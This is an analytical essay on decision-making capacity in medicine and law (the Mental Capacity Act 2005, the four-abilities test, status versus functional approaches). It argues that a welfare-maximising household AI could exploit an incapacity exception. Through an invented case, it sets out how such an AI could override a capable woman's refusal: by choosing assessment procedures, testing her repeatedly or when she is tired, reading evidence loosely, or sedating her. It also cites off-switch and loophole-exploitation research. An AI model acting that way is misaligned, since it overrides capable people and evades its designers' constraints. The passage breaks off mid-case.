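# Decision-making capacity judgments as a loophole for welfare-maximising AI

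## What decision-making capacity is and what follows when it is missing

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In medicine and law, when an adult with capacity refuses an operation or a place in a care home, the refusal normally binds everyone else, even people who are sure it is a mistake. When the adult lacks capacity, somebody else may decide and may override the person, which means acting for the person's own good against their refusal or expressed choice. Anyone who instructs an AI system to respect refusals except from people who cannot decide for themselves borrows this exception from medicine and law.

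*Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) defines capacity for medical purposes as a person's ability to make their own medical decisions. Similar questions come up elsewhere, such as whether a defendant can stand trial. The medical version is fairly new. *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making* (Appel, 2024) recounts how courts developed tests in the nineteenth century for whether someone could make a valid will. Doctors had little use for a test of patients' capacity while they made most of the decisions themselves. In a 1961 survey by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, nearly 90% of American physicians often or always kept cancer diagnoses from their patients. By 1979, in an identical survey, nearly all disclosed the diagnosis. Once patients had the final say, hospitals needed a way to tell which patients were able to make their own decisions.

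### Consent and refusal

A doctor needs the patient's consent before treating. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, gives three conditions for valid consent: the patient has received the appropriate information, is free to make a voluntary choice, and is competent, his word for having capacity. Each condition rules out a different way that a patient's agreement can fail to be her own decision. A patient who hasn't been told that an operation may leave her unable to speak has not agreed to take that risk. If her son threatened her into agreeing, she did not choose voluntarily. If she is too delirious to understand the doctor's explanation, she can't use it to decide. Incapacity therefore undermines acceptance as well as refusal, and Appelbaum warns that a doctor who relies on consent from an incompetent patient may face a claim for treating without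 consent.

In his worked example, a 75-year-old woman with diabetes has a gangrenous foot ulcer and refuses the below-knee amputation her surgeons recommend. She says that her life has been long enough and that she would like her body to be whole when she dies. Her internist, who has known her for 15 years, thinks that she has become more confused over the past year and that she now seems depressed. If she has capacity, the surgeons must not amputate, though she is likely to die as a result. Pope (2025), in *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity*, likewise states the American rule that people with capacity may refuse medically necessary care even if death may follow.

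Three arguments, all found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, support honouring a refusal even when it is a bad one. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, whether or not it is best in itself. Kantians object that taking a decision away from an adult, however mistaken she is, treats her merely as a means to her own good. A consequentialist can accept the third argument. Interference might do more good than harm in a few cases, but if nobody can reliably tell which ones, people do better under a rule against interfering than under case-by-case judgment. Unlike the other two, this argument would fail if somebody could pick out the beneficial cases perfectly.

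The word "normally" allows for exceptions other than incapacity. For example, authorities can commit people to hospital for being a danger to themselves.

### What counts as capacity

Capacity is specific to each decision, so a person can have it for one decision and lack it for another at the same time. Pope writes that a patient with fairly severe cognitive deficits may be able to decide whether to have an intravenous line, and to name somebody to decide for her, but lack capacity for the harder decision of whether to join a clinical trial. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives moving into a care home as an example of a complicated decision that someone who manages everyday decisions may be unable to make.

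Capacity can also change over time. Fever, lack of oxygen, sedatives and fatigue can take it away, and it may come back when they pass. A finding of incapacity, meaning a judgment that a person lacks capacity for a given decision, can therefore go out of date within hours.

Appelbaum uses "competence" and "capacity" interchangeably, as do many philosophers and some courts. Appel wants to keep them separate. He uses "competence" for a legal status that a court decides. Historically, that decision covered all purposes at once. A judge declared a person incompetent, a guardian took over every choice, and only a court could undo it. He uses "capacity" for what a clinician assesses for one decision, and a clinician can reverse the finding the next day. Pope draws much the same distinction between "clinical" and "legal" capacity, and notes a practical consequence. In the United States, a physician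 who has found a patient clinically incapable is often still not entitled to override the patient's stated preference unless a court agrees.

Capacity is also not a measure of intelligence or a medical diagnosis. Someone with a learning disability may understand a simple explanation of a blood test, while a professor with a delusion about her surgeon may be unable to decide about surgery. Appelbaum observes that no diagnosis that leaves a patient conscious always predicts incapacity. Roughly half of people in hospital with an acute episode of schizophrenia are impaired in at least one element of competence, compared with 20 to 25% of people admitted with depression.

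Most American hospitals now assess capacity using four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appelbaum and Grisso (1988) drew these from the legal standards of the time in *Assessing Patients' Capacities to Consent to Treatment*. A serious failure in any one of them can be enough for a finding of incapacity. Testing abilities is one of three general approaches to incapacity; the others judge capacity by the group a person belongs to or by the choice the person makes.

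Understanding means grasping the information that matters to the decision: what is wrong, what the treatment is for, what its risks are, and what the alternatives are, including doing nothing. A man does not understand a hernia operation if it has been explained to him several times in simple words and he still thinks the surgeon plans to remove a tooth.

Appreciation is seeing that the information applies to oneself. Appel imagines a patient who agrees that antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia but thinks he doesn't need them because a magical forcefield protects him. He would pass a test of understanding alone, since he has the general facts right.

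Reasoning is the ability to work with the information, compare the options and get from one's own starting points to a conclusion. Suppose a woman says staying alive matters more to her than anything else, accepts that only surgery will keep her alive, and refuses surgery without being able to connect the refusal to anything else she cares about. Her reasoning has broken down somewhere. If she adds that she has watched two sisters die on the operating table and could not bear the same death, she has connected her refusal to something she cares about, and a doctor who would weigh things differently has no grounds for calling her incapable. Appelbaum states explicitly that this ability concerns how patients reach a choice, and that they remain free to make choices others find unreasonable.

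To express a choice, a patient must communicate a decision, by any means, and keep to it long enough for someone to act on it. A delirious patient who accepts an operation at nine, refuses it at ten and accepts it again at eleven does not meet this standard. Changing one's mind once, after thinking it over or hearing something new, does not count as failing to express a choice.

The woman with the gangrenous foot may well have decision-making capacity. Confusion and depression are reasons to assess her carefully, but Appelbaum concludes that she is competent to refuse the surgery if she can explain what is proposed, accepts that she will probably die without it, can weigh the options and keeps to her decision.

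### The Mental Capacity Act 2005

England and Wales have put all this into a statute, and it makes a good model because the drafting is so explicit. Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lays down five principles. In slightly simplified form:

1. Everyone must assume that a person has capacity until someone establishes the contrary.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help the person decide have failed.
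3. An unwise decision is not, merely as such, a reason to treat a person as unable to decide.
4. Anything that others do or decide on behalf of a person who lacks capacity must be in the person's best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively.

Principles 1 to 3 govern how people judge whether someone lacks capacity, and principles 4 and 5 govern what they may do once they have found that he does. Under the second principle, they must first make a real effort to help him decide. The official notes to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 suggest moving the person to a place where he feels comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help him express his views.

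Under section 2 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity on a matter if, when the decision has to be made, they cannot make it themselves "because of" an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, even a temporary one. Age, appearance, a medical condition or odd behaviour alone cannot establish incapacity. In legal proceedings, courts decide the question on the balance of probabilities, meaning whether incapacity is more likely than not, so a finding can be lawful despite a substantial chance that it is wrong.

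The word "because" in that definition excludes people whose inability to decide has a cause outside the mind or brain. Someone who cannot bring himself to decide because a relative is threatening him has a serious problem, but on the wording of section 2 he does not lack capacity.

Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision. Failing one of these tests is enough, but the section makes each fairly easy to pass. He need only understand the information when it is explained in simple language or with pictures, and retain it for a short period. He can communicate in any form, such as blinking for yes and no if he has locked-in syndrome. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all.

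The statutory test includes retention, which is not on Appelbaum and Grisso's list, but has no item called appreciation. An English assessor who met the man with the forcefield would have to ask whether he can use or weigh the information about pneumonia in his own case.

Under Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, a person is capable with respect to a treatment if she is able to understand the relevant information and able to appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of a decision or of making none. The definition explicitly requires appreciation and, unlike England's, does not make incapacity depend on an impairment of mind or brain. A person who meets neither condition for no identifiable medical reason would therefore lack capacity under Ontario's wording but not under England's. Both laws let capable people refuse treatment against their own interests. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003),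 a case under the Ontario act, a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a man with a mental illness was capable of refusing antipsychotic medication, whether or not the refusal was good for him, so his doctors could not give it to him.

### After a finding of incapacity

Once a person is found to lack decision-making capacity, their refusal no longer settles the matter. Someone else then makes the decision, taking the refusal into account.

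That decider should wait if there is time. Appelbaum would have doctors first look for the cause of the impairment and try to remove it, by treating a fever, say, or by bringing in a trusted friend when fear is stopping the patient from listening. If that fails, the patient's advance directive may state what the patient wants or name someone to decide. Otherwise American doctors usually turn to the family, in an order that many states fix by statute, beginning with the spouse and the adult children. A court may have to resolve disputes that the family cannot. In an emergency, doctors may treat on the presumption that a reasonable person would have consented. In England, section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a carer or doctor who takes reasonable steps to establish whether a person lacks capacity, and who reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that the act is in the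 person's best interests. The carer or doctor is then in the same legal position as if the person had consented. Because the protection depends on reasonable belief, it covers some honest mistakes.

Two main standards guide the decision itself. Under substituted judgment, the decider tries to make the decision the person would have made if able. Under best interests, the decider looks for what is best for the person overall, taking the person's wishes into account. Suppose the woman with the gangrenous foot had told her family for years that she would rather die than lose a leg, and then lost capacity. Someone applying substituted judgment would almost certainly refuse the amputation for her. Someone applying best interests would have to weigh what she said against her survival and her pain, and might decide either way.

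In practice, the best-interests and substituted-judgment standards overlap. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests, but it requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence their decision if they had capacity. Its best-interests test therefore includes much of substituted judgment. Section 4 doesn't specify how much weight those wishes should get, so a decision-maker who cares mainly about health or safety could consider them conscientiously and still set them aside.

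Recent English law also gives some weight to what people who lack capacity accept. On 2 June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed the test for when care arrangements deprive someone of liberty. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026), a person who lacks capacity to decide where to live may still validly consent to the arrangements, for the purposes of that test, by showing that they are content with them. The Care Quality Commission, in *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026), told care providers that this consent does not count as consent to care and treatment, and that their duties under the 2005 act are unchanged.

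### Soft and hard paternalism

Overriding people for their own good is a form of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes this will benefit them. The philosophical case for an exception when someone lacks capacity depends on distinguishing two views of when such interference is justified.

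In Mill's example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander cannot warn him because they share no language. On the soft view, the bystander may hold him back by force to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let go, even if the man means to die. On the hard view, the bystander may at least sometimes keep holding him.

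The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the soft view its best-known defence. In his essay "Legal Paternalism", quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he allows the state to prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Arneson notes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that this permits a lot, because on Feinberg's view there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would prevent people from harming themselves through conduct that is less than substantially voluntary.

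Voluntariness requires more than capacity. The man at the bridge may have all four abilities and merely lack a fact, in which case the remedy is to tell him. But incapacity is the clearest case of a choice that is not fully the person's own. If a patient refuses antibiotics because of an imagined forcefield, a doctor who treats him can argue that she is not setting her judgment above his, since his refusal does not express a judgment about his actual situation. This argument holds only if he does lack capacity. If he has capacity, only hard paternalism could justify treating him against his refusal, even if the doctor sincerely believes he lacks it.

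## Why an exception for incapacity can defeat a rule against overriding people

An assessor is more likely to wrongly find that someone lacks capacity when the assessor favours the outcome that finding would permit. A welfare-maximising AI, which picks whichever action it expects to do most for people's welfare within the rules imposed on it, is in that position whenever someone refuses something it expects to help them.

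In an invented case, Ruth is 70 and lives alone in a house with stairs. A household AI orders her food, keeps her appointments, talks with her every day and has authority to sign contracts for her. Ruth fell twice last winter and has fewer visitors than she used to, and the AI predicts she would be better off in supported housing, with a flat of her own and staff on call. Ruth has visited the place and refuses to go. She says she would rather risk a fall in her own kitchen than be safe in a building full of strangers. She has capacity for this decision.

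The AI's designers have given it one rule: never override a refusal unless the person lacks capacity. They also let the AI judge capacity, because nobody else sees Ruth every day.

### The loophole step by step

Write W(a) for the welfare that the AI expects from an action a. The designers had this in mind:

*Choose a to maximise W(a), but choose an action that Ruth refuses only if Ruth lacks capacity.*

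The AI cannot look up whether Ruth lacks capacity. It has a judgment, and the judgment comes out of some procedure m: a set of questions, a time to ask them, a way of scoring the answers. The AI picks the procedure too, so it actually solves a different problem:

*Choose a and m together to maximise W(a), but choose an action that Ruth refuses only if m returns "lacks capacity".*

The rule then fails in five steps.

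1. The AI expects 75 points of welfare for Ruth if she moves and 60 if she stays.
2. While its judgment is "has capacity", the rule forbids the move, and the best it can get is 60.
3. Different procedures can give different answers about the same person. If any available procedure returns "lacks capacity", then using that procedure and moving Ruth satisfies the rule.
4. That combination is worth 75, less whatever the procedure costs. A maximiser takes it if the cost is below 15.
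5. So the rule blocks the move only when the AI can find no affordable procedure that supports it.

The constraint no longer depends directly on Ruth's actual capacity. Her capacity still matters indirectly, because fewer procedures will classify a plainly capable person as incapable. But the more the AI expects to gain from overriding her, the more effort it can justify putting into finding a procedure that will, so the rule protects her least against the overrides the AI favours most. If the designers fixed a single procedure in advance, and the AI could not influence when it ran or what evidence it used, Ruth would face only that procedure's ordinary errors.

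The aim of maximising welfare can influence an AI's capacity judgments even if those judgments are beliefs, which nobody chooses as they choose actions. Engineers can build something closer to a belief, such as a separate program that estimates capacity without considering welfare, but the AI may still control which conversations that program sees. And if engineers train the whole system on welfare outcomes, training will strengthen whichever judgments led to high scores, even though the system never looks for a convenient answer.

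### Four routes to a finding against Ruth

The AI could find Ruth incapable by reading the evidence loosely, by choosing when and how often to test her, or by raising the standard she must meet because it thinks her choice is dangerous. It could also cause the incapacity, which could be as simple as reordering a sedative that muddles her.

An assessor can interpret the criteria for incapacity loosely without stating anything false. In March Ruth gave her garden as the reason for staying, and in April she gave her neighbours. A friend would conclude that she has two reasons, while an assessor looking for inconsistency could record that her reasons keep changing. Respectable principles can support this kind of interpretation. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems that behave like people, points out that a user under coercion may state her decision firmly, and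 concludes that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy. The paper aims to protect users from manipulation, and its warning against taking agreement at face value is sensible. But an AI could apply the same principle to refusals and disregard how clearly Ruth states hers. The paper recommends looking at how the person reached the decision, including whether her reasons were her own, but in Ruth's house the AI would be the one to judge that.

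Repeated testing raises the chance that a capable person will be wrongly found to lack capacity. Suppose a test wrongly fails a capable person 5% of the time. If Ruth is capable and takes ten independent tests, the chance that she fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the AI tests her every week, the chance rises to about 93% within a year. Even with an error rate of 1%, the chance within a year is about 41%.

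Even if every test is sound, the AI can wrongly find incapacity by treating one failure as enough and ignoring the passes. If it had to run ten tests, count every result and find incapacity only when the person failed at least six, the chance of a false finding would be about three in a million.

These figures assume that errors on different attempts are independent, which they often won't be. If Ruth fails a test because she is hard of hearing, she will probably fail it every time, while someone with good hearing might never fail it. If 5% is an average over people who differ in this way, the chance of at least one false finding in ten attempts is between 5% and 40%.

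An AI that chooses when to test Ruth can raise the probability of a false finding again. If the error rate rises to 15% when she is tired, ten late-evening tests give at least one false finding with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, about 80%. Some of the late failures might be accurate, because Ruth may be unable to weigh up a change of home at eleven at night even though she could do it after breakfast.

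### When an AI has reason to defer

So far the AI has treated Ruth's refusal as an obstacle, but it could also treat it as information, since Ruth probably knows things about her own welfare that the AI does not. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such knowledge gives a machine a reason to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what its plan is worth to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

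Suppose the AI assigns a 70% chance that the move is worth +10 to Ruth and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Moving her without asking has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. If the AI asks, and she always knows whether the move is good for her, she will agree only when it is, and the expected value rises to 7. So an AI that cares only about her welfare gains 3 in expected value by letting her refuse.

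Now suppose Ruth gets it right only with probability q. Asking her is then worth 10q − 3, which is more than 4 only if q is above 0.7. The AI defers only if it thinks Ruth is more reliable about the move than it is. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also treats the human's rationality as a probability, and describes the agent as choosing whether to trust its own belief or the human.

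Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a human who makes random mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the plan as it becomes better for her, and Pr(correction) is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her choices track her interests, and it shrinks towards zero as the robot comes to model her choices as random. Once Δ is negative, a robot that expects the plan to be good carries it out without asking. When the robot is certain what the plan is worth to her, waiting is its best choice only if she is perfectly rational.

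The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and says it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. It adds that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the argument depends on limited reasoning capacity. This exception for incapacity follows from the incentives in the model, which has no rule about capacity.

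Ruth's two protections, the rule against overriding her and the AI's own reason to listen to her, both depend on the AI's estimate of how well she makes decisions. If that estimate is too low, the AI sees less point in deferring to her, and the exception for incapacity also permits it to override her.

The game is simplified to a single round, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that with other sources the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A household AI has many other sources. The human in the game also knows everything relevant to her choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption, letting the human and the AI each see only part of the situation, and proves that the AI can then have a reason to bypass even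 a perfectly rational human. If the AI has records of near-falls that Ruth has forgotten, the obvious remedy, as with Mill's man at the bridge, is to show her the records.

Building more uncertainty into a robot would make it more likely to wait. But in the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value for the person it serves, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

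### What happens as the AI learns about her

A household AI lives with Ruth for years and can learn what she wants from her orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this longer relationship by comparing two robots that receive a series of orders from a human. One always obeys, while the other infers her preferences from the orders and decides each time whether to obey. If the human is perfectly rational, the best possible robot obeys every order. If she isn't, the robot that infers her preferences does better for her by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot is larger the less rational she is, and it follows her orders only when they match what it would have done anyway.

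The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of her. In the paper's simulations, which had ten features that could matter to the human, a robot whose model lacked some of them disobeyed more than it should have, and could serve her worse than blind obedience would. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, which is the safer error.

Suppose the household AI's model of welfare covers falls, nutrition, medication and company, and supported housing scores better than staying at home on all four. If the AI also assumes that nobody prefers falling or loneliness, no weighting of the four makes home the better choice. The AI therefore can't explain Ruth's refusal as a preference and has to treat it as a mistake. But Ruth may care about something the model leaves out, such as living where she can hear the neighbours' children, and the AI would then mistake a gap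 in its model for a defect in her reasoning.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. They prove that a robot should follow almost any sensible first order if it estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the preferences that make the observed orders most probable. They therefore have the robot obey for a trial period and check how often its own calculation agrees with the first orders it receives. If agreement is low, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their setting, a wrong assumption about how rational the human is also does not change what this robot does, whereas the same mistake can mislead the theoretically optimal robot.

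Both results assume that the human's mistakes are random noise around her real preferences. Real people make systematic mistakes, which a learner can easily confuse with preferences. The paper's advice is that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

### Odd values or poor reasoning

Watching Ruth for longer would not by itself let the AI avoid these errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that observing behaviour is never enough to determine what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function,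 some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

Ruth might be refusing because she values her home above her safety and reasons well, or because she values her safety above her home and reasons badly. The AI should leave her alone in the first case, but may have grounds to override her in the second. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows everything the person would do in every possible situation.

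Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, makes things worse here. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation, and argues that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. Every sensible explanation is also about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and gets everything backwards.

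People nonetheless judge each other's reasoning all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which can't be learned from observation alone. An AI that has learned from a great deal of human writing has presumably absorbed many of them, so the theorem doesn't show that it would be unable to assess Ruth. Asking her for her reasons also helps, if the AI already has some idea of what a reason looks like. But in hard cases the shared assumptions aren't enough. The paper cites evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures and between individuals, and that a person's judgment can change when someone argues with them. If two sets of assumptions lead to different conclusions about Ruth, her behaviour can't show which is right, so whoever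 chooses the assumptions decides whether she has capacity.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe what they call the darker side of the argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* If a robot serves an irrational person better by sometimes disobeying her, it may serve her better still by taking control away from her. They add that their own formalism does not yet include self-determination. The off-switch game does not include it either. Both models can represent the consequentialist case for honouring refusals, which is that people usually know best, but not Mill's view that a person's way of life is best because it is her own.

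### Would a benevolent AI judge honestly?

The loophole would matter much less if the AI gave enough weight to the harm of being overridden, because it would then seldom want to override anyone. An AI that cared about Ruth would presumably take into account how humiliating people find it to be declared incapable, and have no interest in a sham assessment. But two problems would remain even if the AI had good intentions.

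The AI may be sincerely wrong about a person's welfare. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) object to representing a person's well-being as a single utility function. Doing so assumes that every part of a life can be measured on one scale, and that trading one part for another is never wrong in itself. Learning the function from behaviour is also error-prone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred preferences, though improving the model reduces them.

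Such errors are also more common among the proposals people refuse. Suppose that 90% of an AI's proposals are good for the people concerned, and that capable people judge 90% of proposals correctly, whether good or bad. Out of 100 proposals, people refuse 9 of the 90 good ones and 9 of the 10 bad ones. So half of the refused proposals are bad, although the AI is right 90% of the time overall. An honest AI could do this calculation and back down, but only if it believed Ruth was right 90% of the time. Once it has attributed her refusal to incapacity, it no longer counts the refusal as evidence and remains 90% sure that its proposal is good for her.

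The other problem is that the AI can choose among defensible judgments. In some capacity cases, a careful assessor could honestly go either way. A welfare-maximising AI will decide these close cases by expected welfare, as it decides everything, so it will find that Ruth lacks capacity when she refuses and has it when she agrees. Quite possibly it will never test her when she agrees. A reasonable person might have made any one of these findings, but together they would be badly skewed.

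A version of this problem arises in *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Positive Alignment* calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing, but it warns that such systems could slide into paternalism and says users should choose the goals. A user might, for instance, authorise a system to help align her immediate actions with her higher-order goals. If Ruth once told her AI to help her stay healthy and independent, it now has to decide whether her refusal of supported housing expresses those goals or is a lapse from them, which is very close to deciding whether she has capacity.

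Some experiments suggest that language models choose interpretations to suit a goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, although when asked separately it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. In another experiment, models applied tax rules of the form "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways. When the experimenters swapped the tax rates, some models changed their reading to suit their client. Results varied a lot between models, and several reasoning models did not exploit the loopholes at all. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model towards particular choices, some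 as innocuous as preferring a later reward to an immediate one. When they gave it written principles requiring the opposite, it increasingly broke them and produced plausible justifications for doing so.

None of this shows that present AI systems skew judgments of capacity towards the outcomes they favour. The experiments used older models, and the goals came from the experimenters' instructions or training. No model had to judge anyone's capacity or was trying to maximise anyone's welfare. Today's assistants are also not simple welfare maximisers of the kind the argument describes. The argument applies to a system only to the extent that its predictions about welfare influence its findings about capacity, and this needs to be tested for each system.

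## Choosing the test: by group, by outcome or by ability

Anyone who builds a capacity check must first decide what counts as showing that a person lacks capacity. Under the status approach, she lacks it because she belongs to a certain group, such as people under 18 or people with dementia. Under the outcome approach, she lacks it because her choice looks bad or unreasonable. Under the functional approach, an assessor tests whether she has the abilities needed to decide, whatever she chooses. The four abilities are the usual clinical version of this approach, and section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is the English statutory version.

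English law mixed status rules with functional ones until the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed it. According to the Commission's *Mental Incapacity* page, the Law Society had published a discussion document in 1986, and in 1989 the case *Re F* drew public attention to the fact that nobody, not even a court, had a procedure for making a medical decision on behalf of an adult who lacked capacity. The Commission's consultation paper *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1993) considered both a functional test and a test of rationality. The Commission's final report, *Mental incapacity* (1995), favoured the functional approach, which Parliament enacted ten years later.

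### Status

Status rules are easy to apply, and people can know in advance how the rules will treat them. They also leave little to the judgment of whoever applies them, which is useful when that person has an interest in the answer. The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991), the first paper of the review, describes an example. A man employed at a mental hospital committed an offence if he had sex with a mentally disordered patient being treated there, whatever he thought of her capacity.

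Group membership is a poor guide to ability. In 1991, people who regularly saw a doctor about a mental illness could not serve on a jury, even if they would have done it well. The rule did not exclude people with severe mental disabilities who lived in the community and had no regular treatment. Status rules have also served prejudice. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities notes in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that legal systems have denied women, particularly married women, and ethnic minorities the power to make decisions with legal effect. The Law Commission's 1995 report found the status approach inconsistent with the aim of letting people make whatever decisions they can, but it kept one status rule. *Mental incapacity implications of the Law Commission report* notes that the proposed law would generally apply only from the age of 16.

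An AI with millions of users often does not know who belongs to the group. Unless it has a reliable record of someone's date of birth, it must infer membership, as some chatbots already do when they predict a user's age. The loophole then moves from judging capacity to judging membership.

Suppose the designers of Ruth's household AI let it override people with dementia. The AI can then override her decision about supported housing without assessing that decision, as long as it concludes that she probably has dementia. It can also decide how much weight to give a missed appointment or a story she has told twice. Ruth is much safer if the designers require a doctor's diagnosis, though the AI manages her appointments and could book her into a memory clinic on a bad day.

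A mistake about status also does more harm than a mistake about one decision. A person wrongly found unable to decide about housing can still refuse a haircut or a loan, but a person wrongly placed in the group loses her protection for everything the rule covers until somebody corrects the record. With ten million users, an error rate of 1% would wrongly place 100,000 people in the group. Many people who do belong to the group will also lose protection for decisions they can make, since many people with dementia can still decide many things.

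### Outcome

The outcome approach has some merit. If a man who has been careful with money all his life gives his savings to a stranger, his friends have good reason to wonder whether something is wrong with him. An assessor who ignored people's choices entirely would have trouble deciding whom to assess. Failing to notice incapacity also does the most damage when the person makes a bad choice.

The Law Commission objected in 1995 that an outcome test "penalises individuality and demands conformity". People differ about what makes a life go well, so a test of whether someone has chosen well tends to become a test of whether she agrees with the assessor. The 2005 act therefore allows an unwise choice to prompt an assessment but not to settle it. But a House of Lords committee that reviewed the act in 2014 found that professionals still treated unwise decisions as evidence of incapacity.

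For a welfare-maximising AI the problem is worse, and a little algebra shows why. Let W(best) be the welfare the AI expects from the option it prefers, and W(chosen) the welfare it expects from what the person chose. An outcome test finds incapacity when

W(best) − W(chosen) > t,

where t is how bad a choice must be before it counts. If t is zero, the test permits the AI to override people in every case where it would want to. The exception has absorbed the rule. A higher t protects people only when the AI thinks little is at stake.

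In Ruth's case the AI expected 75 points of welfare from supported housing and 60 from staying at home, a gap of 15. She therefore lacks capacity if t is 10 but has it if t is 20. Even with t at 20, she would count as lacking capacity if the AI raised its forecast for supported housing from 75 to 81, although nothing about her had changed. How well she explains her reasons doesn't affect the result.

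Human assessors who judge by outcomes at least differ from one another, so a patient whose doctor finds her values baffling may get a more sympathetic hearing from the next. If one model assesses everybody and its account of welfare leaves something out, it will judge that each person who cares about that thing lacks capacity. An AI that gives no value to hearing the neighbours' children would judge that Ruth lacks capacity, along with every other user who stays put for a similar reason.

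### Function

Under a functional test, the AI's finding on capacity no longer depends directly on its forecast. Ruth has visited the supported housing and can describe it. She knows that she fell twice last winter and that another fall could put her in hospital or kill her. She compares that risk with living among strangers and keeps to her decision. She passes on any ordinary reading of the test, and would still pass if the AI thought the move was worth 50 points to her instead of 15.

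The harder parts of an ability test can still lead the AI to treat disagreement as evidence of incapacity. To judge whether a person appreciates her situation, an assessor has to compare her beliefs about it with the facts, which in practice means with the assessor's own beliefs. Suppose the AI puts Ruth's chance of a serious fall this year at 30%. Ruth has since had a second handrail fitted and thinks the chance is much lower. If the AI treats its forecast as fact, it will conclude that she fails to appreciate her situation. It would then be using a disagreement about probabilities as evidence of incapacity, much as it would use a disagreement about values under an outcome test.

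The 2005 act leaves the word "appreciation" out of its test, but "use or weigh" can raise much the same question. Ruck Keene (2015) points out that Northern Ireland's Mental Capacity Bill required a person to be able "to appreciate the relevance" of the information, as well as to use and weigh it.

"Use or weigh" gives the assessor discretion in another way. Ruth says that she doesn't care how many activities the housing scheme offers. The AI could record this as her considered view or as an inability to take the benefits of company into account, because her words fit both descriptions. English judges have had to choose between such descriptions in cases where the patient's life depended on it.

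### King's College Hospital v C

The best-known of these cases is *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (MacDonald, 2015), which reached the Court of Protection in November 2015. The court rules on disputes about capacity in England and Wales, and the judge had to decide whether a woman known as C had the capacity to refuse dialysis.

C had built her life around her looks, men, possessions and what she called a life that "sparkles". Within a year she was treated for breast cancer and lost her long-term partner, her business and her home. In September 2015 she took sixty paracetamol tablets with champagne. She survived with damage to her liver and kidneys, and needed dialysis for four hours three times a week. Her liver consultant put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, though he accepted that it was falling as the weeks passed. She refused dialysis, without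 which she would probably die within five to ten days.

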